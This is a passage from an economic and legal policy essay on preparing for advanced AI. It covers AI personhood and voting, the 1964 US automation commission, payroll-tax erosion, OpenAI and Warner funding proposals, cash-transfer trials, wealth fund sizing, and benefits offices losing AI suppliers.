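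Citizenship would add political rights. Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen was a publicity stunt, but in 2022 Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman considered what would happen to democracy if digital minds could vote and also copy themselves. In a city with 40,000 voters, a company could start 50,000 copies of a citizen AI on the morning of an election and have them all vote for its candidate. Switching them off that evening to save electricity might count as killing citizens. The city could give all the copies a single shared vote, but then it would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to be someone new. It could also limit copying, but that would mean controlling how citizens reproduce. Even someone convinced that AI systems have moral standing could therefore oppose giving them votes, just as people who care about children's welfare don't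 usually want five-year-olds to vote.

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws keep owners and developers responsible, which is sensible for now. A legislature can repeal them if the evidence about AI systems changes, whereas it would be much harder to take citizenship away from millions of systems.

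Bans on legal personhood for AI may be easier to get round than they look. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some American company laws, a person could set up a company, bind it to follow a piece of software's decisions, and then leave. The company could then own property and sign contracts with no human in charge, without the software being a legal person. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. A legislature could settle the matter by requiring every company to have a human in charge, and Britain already requires every company to have at least one human director.

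## Preparing incomes and public services

A bookkeeper who loses her job to an AI agent that works as intended has to rely on unemployment benefits and public services, because liability rules can't help her. Governments pay for these benefits and services largely by taxing wages. If AI took over a lot of paid work within a few years, tax revenue could fall just as more people needed help.

### The automation commission of 1964

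American officials have prepared for job losses from automation before. By 1964 unemployment had been fairly high for a decade, and computers had begun to run assembly lines and do secretarial work. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public. In August 1964 Congress set up a commission to study the problem. Its 14 members included the heads of IBM, Polaroid and the car workers' union, but only two economists, according to The New York Review of Books.

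*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, found that technical progress had sped up, but without a sharp break. Output per hour of work grew by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. The commission blamed high unemployment on weak demand. If each worker produces 3% more every year and the labour force grows by 1.5%, the economy has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep everyone employed, or slightly less if working hours are falling. From 1953 to 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. Growth then picked up to more than 4.5%, helped by tax cuts, and unemployment fell. The unemployment rate was 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014).

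The commissioners still wanted Congress to do a great deal. Their recommendations included:

- 500,000 public service jobs for people who couldn't find other work, at an initial cost of about $2 billion;
- a floor under family incomes, perhaps through a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a set level;
- higher and longer unemployment benefits, which then replaced only about 35% of former pay;
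- 14 years of free public education and a national computer system for matching people to jobs.

Congress never passed the package but adopted parts of it over the next decade, often for other reasons. A 1970 law automatically extended unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. A public jobs programme began in 1971 and grew to about 750,000 jobs in 1978, before the Reagan administration ended it. The House passed President Nixon's version of the income floor in 1970, but the Senate did not. A smaller guarantee for elderly, blind and disabled people began in 1974.

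The commission was right that automation wouldn't cause mass unemployment in the following ten years. But unemployment reached 9% in May 1975, after an oil shock and a recession, and the extended benefits helped people who had lost their jobs. This is good evidence for low-regret measures, since preparations for one kind of job loss proved useful for another.

The outcome of earlier automation is limited evidence that AGI will turn out equally well. In 1966, a US commission on automation concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", so a government could restore employment by increasing demand. But if AI systems can also do the new work, more demand might only lead companies to run more AI systems.

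### What happens to the tax base

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, and corporate income tax about 11%. OpenAI has warned that AI could expand profits while "reducing reliance on labor income and payroll taxes", as quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*.

Suppose an unmarried worker earns $60,000 a year. She and her employer together pay $9,180 in payroll taxes, and she pays about $5,000 in federal income tax, so the government gets about $14,200. Her employer then replaces her with an AI agent that costs $6,000 a year. Counting its share of the payroll taxes, the company saves about $58,600. If all of this becomes taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax brings in $12,300.

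In this favourable case, the government therefore loses only $1,900, and it may get that back by taxing dividends. If the company passes half of the saving on to customers, corporate tax brings in only about $6,150. The company could also report the profit in a country with lower taxes. Social Security and Medicare lose the $9,180 in payroll taxes in every case, and the worker might claim $12,000 in unemployment benefits.

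For this to happen across a whole economy, several things would have to be true:

- AI systems can do most paid tasks, including most of the new ones that economic growth creates.
- They cost less than a person needs to live on.
- Firms adopt them faster than workers can move to other jobs.
- Most of the savings go to owners, whose income governments often tax more lightly. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) gives top US rates of 37% on labour income and 20% on capital gains.

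The employment data so far show less hiring of young people in exposed jobs, which is a long way from this.

Many economists expect new work to replace the old, but it could take decades to appear and may not pay a decent wage. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that didn't exist in 1940, but those jobs appeared over 78 years. In theory, people would have work even if AI were better than them at everything, because chips would be limited and companies would use them where they were most valuable, leaving other work to people. But if an agent can do a year of bookkeeping for $500, few employers will pay a person much more than that.

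Several rival developers would compete on price, so more of the savings would go to customers and less to taxable profits. People would need less money to live on, but the government would collect less tax to support them. A single dominant developer could charge high prices and make enormous profits. Its home country could tax those profits easily, but other countries would find it almost impossible.

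### Three proposals

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Senator Mark Warner has introduced two bills on the subject, one for a workforce fund and another, with Republican senator Mike Rounds, for an Economy of the Future Commission.

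| Proposal | What sets it off | Whom it reaches | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's emergency support | Warning indicators that pass set thresholds | Workers, during major disruption | Possibly higher taxes on capital and automated labour |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Investment returns | Every citizen | Left open |
| Warner's workforce fund | A new law, then votes on spending | Mainly workers who have lost jobs or pay, or can't find a first job | Ending a tax break for AI data centres |
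| Economy of the Future Commission | A new law | Nobody directly | Ordinary public spending |

The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describes OpenAI's proposal for emergency support, which would combine more flexible unemployment benefits, quick cash payments and training vouchers, and would end when conditions stabilised. OpenAI also wants people who lose their jobs to be able to find work in childcare, elder care and similar services. It thinks access to AI should be as widespread as literacy or electricity, with free or cheap versions.

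Employers and unions would also test a 32-hour week at full pay and keep it if output held up. Someone who moves from 40 hours to 32 has to produce 25% more per hour to get the same amount done. In a British trial in 2022, 56 of 61 companies chose to continue with a shorter week after six months. But the companies had volunteered, and the trial had no comparison group.

Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, would fund training, help with housing and childcare during training, and grants to employers that retrain staff instead of dismissing them. Nobody would have to prove that AI caused their job loss. The labour secretary would use data such as benefit claims and entry-level hiring to decide who gets priority, and the list of priority groups includes recent graduates.

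A 1962 US law offered help to workers who could prove they had lost their jobs because of imports, but officials didn't approve a single group until 1969. Proving that AI agents were the cause would be even harder if an employer had simply stopped hiring. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* summarises a paper by Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick, who want Congress to expand the existing unemployment programmes for everyone.

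Funding is the weak part of Warner's bill. Companies can now deduct the full cost of data centre equipment from their taxable profit in the first year, and the bill would make them spread the deduction over several years. At a 21% tax rate, a company that buys $100 million of servers every year and deducts the cost in five equal annual parts would pay $16.8 million more tax in the first year. The extra tax would fall to $12.6 million, $8.4 million, $4.2 million and then zero in the fifth year as the delayed deductions accumulate. The fund would therefore keep receiving money only if data centre spending kept growing. Even then, the transfers would stop after five years, and officials could spend the money only if Congress voted to let them.

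The commission would be cheap, but it could easily take on too much. According to MeriTalk, it would also study research funding, open models for small businesses and safety rules for self-driving vehicles. The 1964 commission made recommendations on water pollution and building codes, which probably didn't help it get the income floor passed. Unemployment fell during that commission's work, but the problem facing a commission on AI might grow before it reported.

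None of the proposals relies on what Brookings calls "brakes", which are limits on automation that buy time for people to adjust.

### Why OpenAI's interest matters

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, took no part in the 1966 recommendations about computers because his company sold computers. OpenAI, by contrast, is recommending policies that could increase its own sales. Public money for access to AI would bring it customers, and a wealth fund that bought shares in AI companies would help raise their value. Discussing how to share the gains from superintelligence is also more comfortable for a developer than discussing whether to build it. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics call the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

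But some of the ideas would cost OpenAI money. The company suggests "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and admits that the gains could concentrate in firms like itself. It also asks for audits of the most powerful models. A government should judge each idea on its merits, and give OpenAI more credit if it supports a specific bill that would raise its own taxes.

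OpenAI is also funding outside research. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that will share $1 million and up to $1 million in computing credits. In one, the Tax Foundation will study how AI could change the balance between taxes on wages and taxes on profits. The results are due in 2027.

### What cash trials can show

Several of these plans would give people money, which researchers have tested many times. In one of the largest American trials, which Sam Altman helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and had about $1,500 a year less income, not counting the payments. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received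 €560 a month for two years with no conditions. They worked about six days more over a year than other unemployed people.

So regular payments don't seem to make most people stop working, at least when the payments are modest and temporary. A national scheme would differ in ways that a trial like these can't measure:

- If every tenant in a city gets $1,000 a month, landlords may raise rents. If only a few do, they won't.
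- Somebody has to pay the taxes for a national scheme, and higher taxes may change how much people work or invest.
- People who know that the money will stop after three years have a good reason to keep their jobs.
- The people in these trials could look for work in an ordinary economy. After AGI there might be little work to find.

Researchers can partly get round the first problem by including whole communities. In Kenya, a charity gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households, and economists compared villages and groups of villages. Local prices rose by only about 0.1%, and each dollar added roughly $2.50 to the local economy. But the money came from abroad, so nobody in Kenya paid higher taxes for it.

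Alaska comes closer to a permanent scheme for everyone. Since 1982 it has paid nearly all residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is usually only $1,000 to $2,000 a year, which few people could live on.

### How large a wealth fund would have to be

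OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* names the Alaskan and Norwegian funds as possible models. Paying $1,000 a year to 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. A fund earning 4% a year after inflation would need $8.5 trillion, or $25,000 per person, to keep up these payments forever.

| Payment per person | Yearly cost | Fund at 3% return | Fund at 4% | Fund at 5% |
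|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year | $340 billion | $11.3 trillion | $8.5 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
| $1,000 a month | $4.1 trillion | $136 trillion | $102 trillion | $82 trillion |

The fund in the second row isn't feasible for now, since $102 trillion is probably more than all the companies on American stock exchanges are worth. The fund in the first row is possible, but it would take about 18 years to reach $8.5 trillion if the government invested $340 billion a year and reinvested all the returns at 4%. If started in 2027, it would reach that size around 2045, well after the Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI but before the expert panel's.

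The government could instead ask AI companies for shares. A 10% stake in companies worth $10 trillion would be worth $1 trillion. An annual yield of 4% would provide $40 billion a year, or about $118 for each American.

The great advantage of a fund that owns AI companies is that it should do best when AI is replacing workers. It would also suit countries with no frontier developer. The Philippines, for example, could buy shares in the American companies whose AI might close its call centres. The protection is incomplete, because competition between several AGIs could keep profits low, and the fund might not own shares in the company that came to dominate.

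Politicians can also spend the money on something else. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. AGI could put governments under similar pressure, because their other revenue might be falling when people most needed the dividend.

### Automatic support and support that needs a vote

Unemployment insurance automatically pays out more when more people lose their jobs, but the extra help during the pandemic required votes in Congress. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. It let the payments lapse at the end of July and didn't agree on a smaller supplement until late December, though some people got a few weeks of aid from disaster funds in between.

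If legislators vote on a measure during a crisis, they can tailor it to that crisis, and voters can hold them responsible for it. But legislators can also amend an automatic measure, and people can pay their rent in the meantime.

Automatic support depends on the rule that starts and stops it. Under the basic version of the 1970 law, a state pays up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when two things are true of its insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers who are claiming:

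1. The rate is at least 5%.
2. The rate is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

Suppose AI raises a state's unemployment rate from 3% to 6% and it stays there. In the second year, the average of the previous two years is 4.5%, so the rate is well above the required 120% of that average. In the third year, the average is also 6%, so the rate no longer meets the requirement and the extra benefits stop, even though nobody has gone back to work. The rule therefore suits temporary recessions much better than permanent job losses. States can adopt other versions, and any state that expects lasting job losses should check which one it has.

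National unemployment figures can also hide losses in one occupation. If 500,000 clerical workers lost their jobs, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. The Progressive Policy Institute, one of the groups OpenAI is funding, is designing "livelihood insurance" that would start when an occupation as a whole changed, which could help clerical workers early. A graduate who has never had a job would get nothing from a scheme based on past wages, so she would need training or a cash payment that doesn't require a work record.

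The office also has to be able to make the payments. Congress chose a flat $600 in 2020 partly because many states' old computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. As a result, about two-thirds of the people who qualified could get more from benefits than they had earned at work. A government that has passed an automatic scheme but never sent a test payment isn't ready.

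### When the AI supplier is suspended

A benefits office that uses AI agents to decide claims could lose them during the crisis it is meant to help with if the government suspends the model. Losing one supplier has already disrupted American hospitals. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical bills and insurance approvals, and its systems were down for weeks. In a survey of nearly 1,000 American hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care.

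A hospital or benefits office needs to prepare four things:

- a list of the tasks its agents do, with the longest time each can safely stop (minutes for a warning about a dangerous prescription, perhaps a month for a staff survey);
- a second model from a different developer, already tested on the urgent tasks;
- its own copy of its records and instructions, in a form that another system can read;
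- enough staff who can do the urgent tasks by hand.

The last of these is the most expensive, and managers will be tempted to cut it. Suppose a benefits office gets 2,000 claims a day and an officer can decide 20 a day without AI, so the office would need 100 officers to keep up. If it has kept only 25, the backlog grows by 1,500 claims a day, and a suspension of ten working days leaves 15,000 people waiting. If the agents can handle 2,500 claims a day when they return, clearing the backlog takes another 30 working days. The first emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, or about 32 working days, which would leave about 48,000 people waiting.

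The office can reduce the harm by paying existing claimants the same amount as last month and correcting mistakes later, so that its officers can concentrate on new claims. It should also switch the agents off for a day every year to find out what stops working. If the managers think this test is too risky, the office already depends too much on its supplier.
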